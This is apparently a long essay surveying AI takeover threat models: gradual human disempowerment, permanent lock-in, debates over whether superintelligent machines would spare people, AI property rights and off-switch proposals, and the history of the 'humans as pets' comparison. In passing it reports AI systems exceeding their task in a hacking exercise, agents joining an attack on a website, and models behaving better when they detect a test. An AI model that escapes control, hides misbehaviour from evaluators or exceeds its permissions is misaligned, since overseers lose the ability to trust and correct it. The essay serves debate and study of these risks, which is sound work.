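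This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it offers little reassurance about most people, who would have no more leverage under a few dozen owners than under the machines. Kaczynski described the same outcome, with control held by a tiny elite. Even on the critique's account, this could happen without anyone plotting it, because elites could let markets and competition take their course.

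The same writer also tries to make the strongest case that total disempowerment could happen, and finds it stronger than expected. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies in several rival blocs sell machines that flatter their customers and keep most of what they produce for the machines' own aims. People who object deploy fewer machines and fall behind, and everyone else adopts beliefs that make the arrangement seem right. The leaders could stop it, but their lives are not in danger, so they don't try very hard. The writer finds the story coherent but doubts that cultures would change so much, partly because culture often changes when an older generation dies, and people in such a future would live much longer.

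*Also very rough response*, a defence of the original paper, replies that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings can live on wages, but someone who lives entirely on dividends may starve if the state stops protecting that income. The paper also questions whether people who nominally head an institution really control it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. AI systems might likewise serve the institution while ministers put their names to the results.

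Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II lost his throne. The objection is partly fair, and it makes the history look more like a takeover by force, but the crown kept losing power long after the fighting ended. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708. No law took the veto away from her successors, but they stopped using it, and it would now be almost unthinkable for one to try.

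*How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents a legal identity, responds to the worry about disempowerment partly by saying that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares such answers, which trust one institution to rescue another, to a shell game. Economists expect the state to fix the economy, political scientists expect culture to fix the state, and so on, while people become less necessary to all these institutions at the same time.

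That reply works only if everything weakens together. The critic reasonably asks why institutions that start out fairly healthy would not repair one another, just as failing ones weaken one another. Kulveit and colleagues explain which way the pressure pushes, since the need for human work falls in every system, but they do not measure how strong it is compared with laws, habits and people's wish to keep what they have.

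People might also resist losing control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control show a society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down. As examples of resistance, he cites English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a permanent, worldwide loss of control less likely.

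Jedlička's examples had different outcomes. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, and the machines stayed in use. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not make new shows without writers. Resistance seems to work best while the people resisting are still needed. Jedlička's point is strongest as a reason to expect people to act early, since those who expect to lose their jobs can organise while they still have them.

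### What would make the loss permanent

*Lock-in* is an arrangement that the people living under it can no longer change. No political or social order has been permanent so far, because foreign armies overthrow governments, rulers grow old and die, new technology and social conditions favour different values, and subjects rebel. For example, General Franco controlled Spain until he died in November 1975, and Spaniards voted in a free election nineteen months later.

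Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove these sources of change. In their account, an institution could preserve an exact record of its purpose, have AI systems carry it out faithfully, and prevent anything from disrupting them. A dictator has to trust successors who will reinterpret him, but an institution run by AI could keep its original instructions and even copies of the original AI to settle what they mean.

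The preservation step is the easiest to check. Suppose a stored copy of a single digit has a probability *p* of corruption each year, and a machine compares three copies every year and restores whatever the majority shows. The digit is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same way in the same year, which has a probability of

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 3 in a million. With five copies it falls to about 1 in 100 million, and more copies cost very little. As with the missile sensors, this works only if the failures are independent. A flaw in the comparing machine could corrupt every copy at once, so someone would need to vary the equipment as well as add copies.

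Carrying out old instructions faithfully is much harder than preserving them, because cases will arise that their author never imagined. A system could preserve every word and still do something he would have hated. Like the monkey's paw in Wiener's warning, it would grant the wish literally, but it could keep doing so for a very long time, and the people living under it would be no freer to change it.

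Preventing disruption requires the most power. A regime with strong rivals can still lose a war, so lock-in on this scale needs either a single dominant institution or an unbreakable agreement among the strongest ones. AI could deal with rebellion by supplying police who never defect, and with old age by supplying officials who never retire. Finnveden and colleagues argue that very long stability is technically feasible, but treat its likelihood as a separate question. Before their paper, a proponent of the idea had admitted in the Cold Takes essay *Weak point in "most important century"* that their own main treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested on informal notes by Riedel.

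Gradual disempowerment would not necessarily produce this kind of lock-in. In that scenario, firms and states keep competing, so the order they produce might keep changing indefinitely without people being able to steer it. That order would not be designed to preserve a founder's intentions, and it might break down and give people another chance to take control. But after a few generations without skills or leverage, people might have nothing to put in its place.

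### Ways back

Broad ownership may be the most direct protection, because owners receive income whether or not anyone needs their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state could tax AI, give everyone a stake in the market, and require people to live on the returns without selling the stake. The ban on selling matters, but people's share of capital could still shrink if some firms had no human owner. Suppose people own 90 per cent of a country's capital and such firms own the rest. All capital earns 10 per cent a year, but people spend seven-tenths of their returns while the firms reinvest everything. People's wealth then grows by 3 per cent a year and the firms' by 10 per cent, so the firms own half of the capital after about 33 years. If the law never lets a machine or an ownerless firm keep its own earnings, people's share cannot shrink this way, however much they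 spend. As the critic notes, competition does not obviously force a country to abandon such a law, since an AI system can make just as much money for a human owner.

Votes also give people power when their labour is no longer needed, as long as those who carry out the law obey the winner of an election. Replacing human officials with machines could make this obedience more reliable if the machines are built to follow the courts and refuse every illegal order, or much less reliable if they are built to obey every order from whoever holds the password. People have to choose between these designs before the machines are in place, while soldiers and officials still have some leverage.

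Keeping human skills in practice is the easiest protection to start with. A hospital could have its doctors do one colonoscopy in ten without software, though they would miss a few more adenomas, and a ministry could run part of its work by hand for a week every year. These exercises would also show how far a skill had declined, which nobody can learn from results produced with the machine's help, but they would not give people power over an owner who refuses to hand over the controls.

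Rivalry among machines could help if it kept them from combining against people, as predicted on the blog Marginal Revolution. Recent evidence is mixed. The price cartel in the vending contest collapsed, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents belonged to one company and were working on the same evaluation, so a society would probably be safer with systems from competing makers than with thousands of copies of one system. But even rivals that never combine against people may not protect them. A king who needed allies against his barons sought the towns' support because they had money and men to offer. Competing machines, or their owners, would have the same reason to seek people's support only while people still had something to offer.

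## Whether machines in control would let people live

Minsky's line about living at the computers' sufferance assumes that people would still be alive. A machine that ran everything and could kill everyone might spare people because it found them useful. Keeping them alive might take so few resources that it never bothered to remove them. It might care about them slightly, or keep to laws and bargains that happened to protect them.

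In one of the oldest stories of a robot takeover, the robots have a reason to let a human live. Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", and *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists it among the early treatments of the danger. In the play, the robots kill everyone except a builder called Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. Later they find that they need him, because someone has burned the instructions for making new robots and nobody else is left who might work them out again.

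### What people could still sell

The English economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine, for example when each can either finish designs or clean solar panels.

| | Designs in an hour | Panels cleaned in an hour | Designs given up per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
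| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it could finish five designs in the time it takes to clean one panel. If it gives the person two designs for each panel she cleans, it gives up 40 designs to get 20 panels cleaned, instead of the 100 it would lose by cleaning them itself. She gets four designs for an hour of cleaning, when she could have finished only one herself. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Some trade benefits both sides unless the machine is better at both jobs by exactly the same factor.

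However, this result doesn't guarantee that her work will pay for her food. If she works ten hours a day, she cleans 20 panels and saves the machine one hour, so it will pay her at most 100 designs a day. She needs a plot of land to grow her food. Suppose the same plot, covered in solar panels, would run another machine for two hours a day. That machine would finish 200 designs, so machines can bid the rent up to 200 designs a day, twice the most she can earn. She can live by her work only if the land and energy she needs would run a machine for less than the one hour a day that her work saves.

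This assumes that machines are cheap to copy and that energy is what limits their number. If chips were scarce and energy plentiful, nobody could use her plot to run another machine, and she could probably afford the rent. But the comparison gets worse for her as machines do more with each unit of energy. A good wheat field yields about a third of a watt of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, while a solar farm in the same climate yields perhaps 10 watts of electricity. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and the land that provides it could instead supply about 3 kilowatts of electricity, enough for two or three of the processors that run today's AI models.

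Yudkowsky makes the same objection to Ricardo's argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished from his Twitter posts. He points out that comparative advantage assumes the worker stays alive however little she earns. It did not protect horses after the car arrived, because their work was not always worth their hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. He adds that Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the trade was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

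Unlike horses, people can own the land they depend on. A cleaner who owns her plot doesn't have to outbid anybody for it, and if she owns a second, she can rent it out for more than she ever earned by cleaning. Rising rents would ruin people who live off their work but enrich those who live off their property, as long as somebody enforced their title to it.

Machines might also need human workers for some years after a takeover, to do jobs such as mining copper and repairing power stations. Killing everyone early would then be a mistake even for a machine that intended to do it eventually, but people would lose this protection once robots could do the work.

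### Good's redundant people

In a 1970 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, Good imagined machines taking over and people becoming "redundant and ultimately extinct". The machines' complex society would carry on, but he thought it would be pointless with nobody left to take an interest in it. He called it a "zombie world", assuming that machines cannot be conscious.

Good did not think a world of machines that feel nothing would be the worst possible outcome. In many human societies, most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, and he judged the total value of such societies to be negative. A world of unfeeling machines would rank higher because its value would be zero. The comparison is valid on his assumptions, but it covers only miserable societies. By the same arithmetic, a society whose members are mostly glad to be alive has positive value, so replacing it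 with unfeeling machines would be a loss. If the machines turned out to be conscious, the calculation would have to include them too.

Good doesn't explain how redundancy would lead to extinction. Pensioners are redundant in his sense, but they survive on their savings and other people's work. Redundant people would die out only if they also lost the land that feeds them, stopped having children, or were removed by the machines. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might make the human race redundant or, alternatively, that it might develop a different form of life.

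### The sunlight that reaches Earth

If nobody needs people, their survival may depend on how much they cost to keep. One measure is the share of the Sun's output that Earth receives. Earth, with radius *R*, intercepts a disc of sunlight with area π*R*². At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*². The share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)².

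Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. A person runs on about 100 watts, as MIRI notes, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing food wastes most of the light that falls on the fields.

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that people would be safe because the solar system is so large that a *superintelligence*, the usual modern term for Good's ultraintelligent machine, would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky replies by comparing the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77 of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Each is about the same tiny share of the total. Arnault can easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but he won't do it unless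 he wants to. Similarly, a machine that built a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors around the Sun, could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy. It would still get slightly more energy by closing the gap, and Earth would then freeze.

The reply works against arguments that rely on size alone, but it also assumes that some machine would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky defends this assumption partly on commercial grounds. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also describes a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 found that the computer it was meant to attack had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and made it print the answer. He argues that training on hard problems produces systems that persist like this.

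The example shows persistence, and the break-ins of 2026 show more of it. But o1's task was to find one answer, and an agent that stops once it has the answer doesn't need the Sun's energy. The argument is stronger for an open-ended objective, such as raising output every year, because more energy always helps. Only one machine needs to have such an objective for the argument to hold, provided that the others can't or won't stop it from expanding.

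The figure of one part in 2.2 billion also understates the share of a machine's resources needed to spare people in the early years. It compares Earth with everything a machine could collect once it had surrounded the Sun. Until then the machine would have only Earth's resources, and farming takes up more than a third of the planet's land. People would therefore have to survive a period when sparing them took a much larger share of what the machine had.

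### How much concern would be enough

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the case for expecting extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that a machine could draw energy from both the Sun and Earth's forests, as long as burning the forests yields more energy than it takes. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another that might rival it, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Horses are still around because some people like them, but Soares thinks getting a machine to like people in that way is almost as hard as getting it to share human aims completely.

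Paul Christiano, who once led a language model safety team at OpenAI, replied in a comment below the article that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would gain a machine between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, because keeping Earth livable would slow the machine's industrial growth by perhaps a month. That estimate is plausible for a patient machine that expects to use starlight for ten billion years, since a month is one part in 120 billion of that time.

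A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano observes that people gladly spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A machine with motives as mixed as a person's could easily care enough about people to give them a trillionth of its resources. The danger of a rival superintelligence doesn't change this much. Another participant noted that a machine could protect each person with several superintelligent guards using few of its resources. If each person's guards used 10 kilowatts, guarding 8 billion people would take about one five-trillionth of the Sun's output.

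Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought machines were more likely to wreck the climate through rapid industrial growth than to block out the Sun. The world now uses about 19 terawatts of energy. If machines doubled that every year for a decade, using nuclear plants or orbiting collectors, the heat released would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the planet absorbs, enough to warm it by something like 10°C.

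He thought conflict was the most likely reason for people to die. A machine with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a month. But if two hostile machines each double their industry every month, one that pauses for a month to protect the climate ends up with half as much industry as the other. As in the payoff table for firms, neither can safely hold back alone. Weak machines could be dangerous for a similar reason, because they might have to threaten or kill people to win.

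Soares replied that he had been writing only about a wholly indifferent machine. He thought it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something like people, but expected such a machine to build an improved version of them. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered. In another exchange with Christiano, he conceded that a machine might keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano thought that too pessimistic, because someone trying to help a weaker creature usually tries something else if they can see that it hates the help.

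The two agree that complete indifference in a powerful and ambitious machine would be fatal to people. They disagree about how often minds come to care slightly about weaker beings, and whether such care respects what those beings want. Humans are the only example of a species with this much power, and they do care somewhat about animals, although nobody designed them to. That favours Christiano, but a single example is weak evidence.

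Humans' slight concern for other species has also not always been enough to save them. Passenger pigeons once numbered in the billions in North America, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Saving the species would have cost each American very little, and most would probably have agreed to pay. But the hunters were competing with one another and nobody was responsible for protecting the birds, so nobody arranged it in time.

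### The 2025 book and an answer to it

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, according to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. Soares repeated the condition about current techniques, which the title omits, on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The fifth chapter discusses whether machines would trade with people or leave them alone, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*.

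Another page of the online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, gives their fullest answer to Christiano's kind of argument. They say that a machine could behave well 95 per cent of the time without being 95 per cent kind, because it might care about something that only resembled kindness in the situations it was trained on. Its other preferences would also interfere. Conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could, and a machine that wanted to preserve people might similarly change them first.

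Even a machine that spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" could interpret the phrase in many ways. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them because they far outnumber humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They expect that a machine would never come to care about people at all.

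The examples support a different conclusion from the book's title. Everyone dies in some of them, but in others people survive, either governed forever by the values of the 2020s or altered to suit the machine. These futures could be terrible, but they are closer to being kept as pets, as Minsky imagined, than to extinction. The list is better evidence that a machine with slight concern for people would not give them a good future than that it would not keep them alive.

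In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt separates the causes of death. He assumes that machines whose aims differ from their makers' have already taken over, and he calls his figures rough guesses.

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth that leaves people nowhere to live | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Machines that want to kill people or remake them | 4% |
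| Together, as he rounds it | about 25% |

In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average across all cases is about half of humanity. He counts as dead anyone whom the machines change drastically without consent. That would include some of the altered people in the book's examples, so the two sides are closer than their headline numbers suggest.

Most of his hope comes from his estimate of an 85 per cent chance that machines will have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive won't be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70 before making small adjustments. A reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the result to 8 to 12 per cent. Neither can show that the other is wrong, because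 there is no superintelligence to examine.

A machine might spare people even if it had no affection for them. Greenblatt includes the possibility that someone else, such as aliens the machine might meet later, would offer it something in return for sparing people. He also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate both keep a bargain because each can predict what the other would do. Most of the reader's 10 to 15 per cent also depends on aliens. They would have to care about humans in particular, because aliens who just liked happy creatures could bargain for other ones instead.

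Greenblatt gives several reasons why a machine's slight motive to spare people might fail. The machine might be in a race, or so impatient that a month's delay mattered greatly to it. It might also never act on the motive, since human organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities. Or it might spare people in a way they would not choose, because that took fewer resources. He thinks preserving Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of the machine's resources, but keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil would take even less. Running copies of their minds on a computer might take only a trillionth.

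### Living under the machines' law

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people should rely less on what machines want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post, he asks what someone would look for in a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she would care very little about how the citizens answered a survey on values and would want low prices and laws that protect her savings. Hanson argues that people should want the same from machines far more capable than themselves.

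Comparative advantage failed to protect the woman who cleaned panels because she owned nothing, whereas Hanson's retired people own property. If people kept only a millionth of an economy that had grown a billion times larger, their total income would be a thousand times what it is today. Rising prices for land and energy might offset much of that gain, but any land people had kept would also be worth more.

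Hanson argues that machines would respect people's property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. If a court cancelled people's titles, a machine might conclude that its own were at risk. This gives even an indifferent machine a reason to leave people alone, but only if it has rivals strong enough to make a court useful to it. A reader commented on the post that a single central power could ignore the law, so the law would have to prevent one from forming.

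Powerful groups have also enforced property law strictly among themselves while denying its protection to others. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Six years later the army removed the Cherokee anyway, and thousands died. Settlers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk, because everyone could see who was a settler and who was Cherokee. Machines could tell people from machines just as easily. Hanson's protection would be stronger if the law made it hard to separate human property from machine property, for instance if people and machines owned shares in the same companies.

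Another reader objected that if engineers can build a machine that obeys the law, they can probably give it other good values too. Hanson can answer that most people obey the law partly because others enforce it, so engineers would have less to achieve under his plan. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that machines that wanted above all to please people would be worth far more to people than machines that merely traded with them. That is true, but such machines are also much harder to build, and people can accept living among machines that don't adore them, just as a retired person can accept living in a safe country whose citizens don't adore her.

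### Rights for machines

The law might keep the peace better if it also protected machines, because a machine that can own nothing, and that its owners can delete, loses little by fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect that human-level AI systems will by default pursue goals that people don't want, which would put the two sides in strategic competition. This would be another prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the fight would do great damage.

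The 2024 version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can. It argues that a bare right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection the law gives some animals, would do little because it gives a machine nothing to trade with. A machine that can enforce a contract can do a small job, collect its pay and do another, so that each side comes to have something to lose. Goldstein's 2024 abstract compares this to how trade between countries promotes peace.

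Invented numbers show when the remedy would work. Let *t* be what the machines gain from trade with people each year, and *n* the number of years they look ahead. Let *S* be what they would seize in a war and *K* what the war would cost them. Peace pays better for them when

*nt* > *S* − *K*.

Suppose machines gain 3 units of value a year from trading with people and look 20 years ahead. Peace is then worth 60 to them. A war in which they seize 50 and lose 10 is worth 40, so they keep the peace. Once robots have taken over most of the work people used to do, trade may be worth only 1 a year. Peace would then be worth 20, less than the 40 they could still gain from war. The machines would probably also lose less in a war as they grew stronger.

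Contracts would thus prevent conflict best while people were still useful to the machines and least in need of protection. People could still use those years to work out how to build safer machines. But giving machines property rights would also create wealth that no person owns, and that wealth could outgrow people's own.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes an agreement that gives AI systems inalienable ownership of their own programs and of the computers they need. To the objection that a superintelligence might keep the agreement only at first, it answers that AI systems would need the agreement for protection from one another as well as from people. This is Hanson's argument again, and it has the same weakness, since machines could keep an agreement among themselves and drop the clause about people.

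Other critics worry that rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous machine. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute this objection to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the physicist Max Tegmark. Alexander and Simon reply that American law already lets the state detain people before trial or quarantine them. Suspending a machine while storing its program and memory would be a similar restriction, since the machine could resume later, but permanently deleting it would be much harder to justify.

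Alexander and Simon go further than Salib and Goldstein. They doubt that a company's legal personhood would reassure a machine in a dispute over its survival, because the state can cancel it. They think only the rights of a natural person, which no state may revoke, might do that. They don't propose such rights for today's language models, and describe their plan as a second choice in case a ban on more advanced systems fails. An earlier paper, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), similarly suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AI a reason to cooperate.

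The legal argument answers the legal objection. A machine whose only goal was to go on existing might accept suspension if it expected people to restart it. One whose goal was to raise output every year would lose a year's output for each year in storage, and a promise to restart it later would not make up for that loss. A court order suspending a machine would also not end a country's dependence on it.

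### What "if we're lucky" concedes

Any prediction about whether the machines would let people live depends on assumptions about the machines that nobody can yet test. The table gives the most likely result under each assumption, if the machines have enough power to do as they please.

| If the machines... | then people probably... |
|---|---|
| still need human work | live until robots can do it |
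| are indifferent and want little | live, unless they get in the way |
| are indifferent and always want more energy | die out |
| care slightly about existing people and have no urgent rivalry | live on a tiny share of what there is |
| care slightly but are at war or in a race | die in large numbers, perhaps all of them |
| care about something that only resembles people | are altered or replaced |
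| need a common law that includes people | live on what they own |

Machines that didn't share human aims would still let people live if they had even slight concern for the people who actually exist and could act on that concern without giving up too much else. But if their objectives omitted human interests and they kept expanding their use of resources, they would by default drive people extinct, even without hating them. Extinction is therefore a serious possibility after a takeover, though the evidence doesn't show that it is certain.

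Taken literally, the words that *Life* attributed to Minsky mean that people "would survive" at the computers' sufferance and would need luck only to become pets. That is too generous to the machines, because once they no longer needed human work, people without enforceable property would need luck just to stay alive. The hope of becoming pets also depends on the machines having some affection for people, since people keep pets because they like them. Soares and Christiano disagree about whether machines would have that affection.

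Whether people survive would depend partly on human choices as well as luck. The way developers train a machine partly determines whether it has any concern for people, and government policy partly determines whether it has to race a rival. Solving the problem of control first, as Minsky and Papert advised, would leave much less to luck.

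## What being kept as pets would mean

The lucky outcome in *Life* is that machines in control spare people and look after them as pets. The comparison with pets was more than a century old when the magazine printed it. People have used it as a warning, a joke and a comfort, and one man used it first as a warning and then, about three months later, as a comfort.

### From Butler's horse to Musk's Labrador

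Butler made the comparison in the same 1863 letter in which he called for war on machines. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the pen name Cellarius. In it he predicts that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He writes that people will probably be better off as domestic animals than in their present wild state, because machines will have a reason to treat them kindly. Machines depend on people to build, fuel and repair them, much as people depend on livestock, but he notes that machines do not eat meat.

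This comfort lasts only while machines depend on people. Butler admits that machines already help to make other machines, and that people have an interest in taking this further. He is also hard to take at face value, since the same passage claims that meat-eating has made animals much happier on balance. Nine years later, in his *Erewhon*, the professor who wants machines destroyed attributes the argument to other people and complains that many seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future".

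Darrach used the line about pets as a warning, whatever Minsky's exact words and tone were. He then sought reassurance from Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory who had a house full of dogs and children. Quillian hoped that people and machines could work together, but he told Darrach that if they couldn't, his loyalties were with intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

Claude Shannon's comparison of humans to dogs is the most quoted version of this idea, usually in a form that changes its meaning. TechRadar presents it as a warning, in which Shannon imagines people becoming to robots what dogs are to humans and adds that he is "rooting for the machines". In the interview that Liversidge (1987) reprinted as *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Shannon made the two remarks in answer to different questions. Liversidge asked whether it depressed him that chess computers were getting so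 strong, and Shannon replied that he had always been on the machines' side. Later Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, and Shannon said he could, very easily, before making the remark about dogs. The reprint differs slightly from the version in *Omni* magazine, so an editor there may have joined the two answers. Either way, Shannon made the dog comparison while talking cheerfully about friendship. A few years later he doubted that machines "would take over", according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*.

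Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, raised the idea of human pets as a warning. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) told readers to prepare for slavery, with "human farms and maybe even human pets". His 1998 book *In the Mind of the Machine* describes the farms, in passages that Fehlinger (1999) copied to a mailing list. Being a pet would be better than being a labourer in Warwick's 2050, where machines select labourers at birth, castrate them, put them to work at 12 and incinerate them when they wear out, usually at 27 or 28.

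Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, changed his mind about what it would mean for humans to become pets. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that machines would get rid of slow humans to run companies more efficiently. In the extract on the blog Afflictor, he wonders whether people will be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on, and says the thought made him resolve to treat his own dog well. Entis reported this as a grave prediction in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*. In June, Snyder (2015) reported in *Apple's co-founder*, Wozniak told a conference in Texas that things would turn out well, because machines would be clever enough to know that they had to keep nature, and people are part of nature. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes another reason he gave at the same event, that machines would realise they needed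 people.

Wozniak's two reasons for machines to keep people, that they would want to preserve nature and that they would need us, describe a nature reserve and a farm rather than a pet. He doesn't explain what the machines would need people for. He gave his dog steak on the principle of "do unto others", because he expected people to become pets themselves. A machine in charge would not expect to become a pet, so it would not have that reason to be generous.

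Elon Musk used the comparison in March 2015, in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. In the transcript of StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he says people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky", the same condition as in *Life*. Snyder's article omits the condition and says Musk predicted that robots will treat humans as Labradors. In the interview, one of the two men then suggests that machines would keep docile humans, get rid of violent ones and breed from the rest. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, and some readers credit Musk with the idea, but Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'*, attributes it to Tyson.

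### A mother instead of an owner

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, proposed a different comparison, a mother and her baby, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he expects any capable AI agent to develop two aims, staying alive and getting more control. He doubts that people can keep such agents obedient by force. He thinks they should instead give AI something like a mother's instincts, because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Entrepreneur. He added that he didn't know how to build such a machine.

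Hinton has since argued that machines clever enough to rewrite their own programs could delete their maternal instinct, so they would have to want to keep it. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that in Tenerife in October 2026 he compared them to a mother who would like to sleep through her baby's crying but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that in Toronto he said only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and that he called the proposal the best he could do so far.

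His claim that this is the only model is too strong. Voters control officials who know far more than they do, and a landowner with little education can dismiss a brilliant lawyer. But voters and landowners have leverage, which a baby lacks. Mothers and babies may well be the best example of control without leverage, the kind of control people would need if machines no longer depended on them.

A baby has only limited control over its mother. Its cry brings somebody to the cot, but the mother decides what to do next, and she will have the baby vaccinated however loudly it objects, because she knows better than it does what is good for it. In the off-switch game, a machine had the same reason to hide the switch from a toddler. Hinton's machines would respond to people's distress without having to follow their decisions.

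Critics have mostly attacked the idea of a maternal instinct. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* mocks it, and Qubit's *Az AI keresztapja szerint anyai ösztönökkel kellene ellátnunk az AI-t* (2025), which relays Futurism's criticism in Hungarian, points out that bonding with a baby is often learned, takes time and does not come to every mother. This is a stronger objection to the word "instinct" than to the proposal. If people can learn to care for a baby, perhaps machines can learn something similar. But it also weakens the guarantee, since some mothers never bond with their babies and a few harm them.

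The psychologist Gary Marcus objects to Hinton's broader claim that AI systems are a new kind of being. He argues that language models only imitate the language of real beings by predicting the next word, according to Glavcom's *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот*. An AI that perfectly imitated care would still feed the baby, but nobody could be sure it would keep doing so in situations unlike those it had learned from. Testing might not settle this, because Hinton warns that a system can detect a test and behave better during it. He calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

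Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected the comparison for another reason the day after Hinton's speech. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves, and even a baby with a devoted mother has very little of that ability.

### What an owner does

A dog's owner feeds it and takes it to the vet, and people who call the comparison with pets comforting are thinking of this care. The owner also confines the dog, decides whether it breeds, chooses it for traits that suit the household, and may give it up or have a vet kill it.

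Humans kept as pets would almost certainly get food and medical care, since there is little point in keeping people and letting them starve. They would probably also be confined, though the area might be as large as a continent. To stay in control, a machine would have to keep people away from its power supplies and prevent them from building a rival. Most people might hardly notice the confinement, since they never go near a power station.

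If the human population kept growing, it would outgrow any fixed allowance of land or energy, and a keeper would have to limit births unless people did so themselves. At 1 per cent growth a year, the population would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years. Birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to keep the population steady, so the keeper might instead have to encourage births, as zoos do with pandas.

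Breeding people for docility would work, but slowly by a machine's standards. Animal breeders estimate the change in a trait per generation as

*R* = *h*²*S*,

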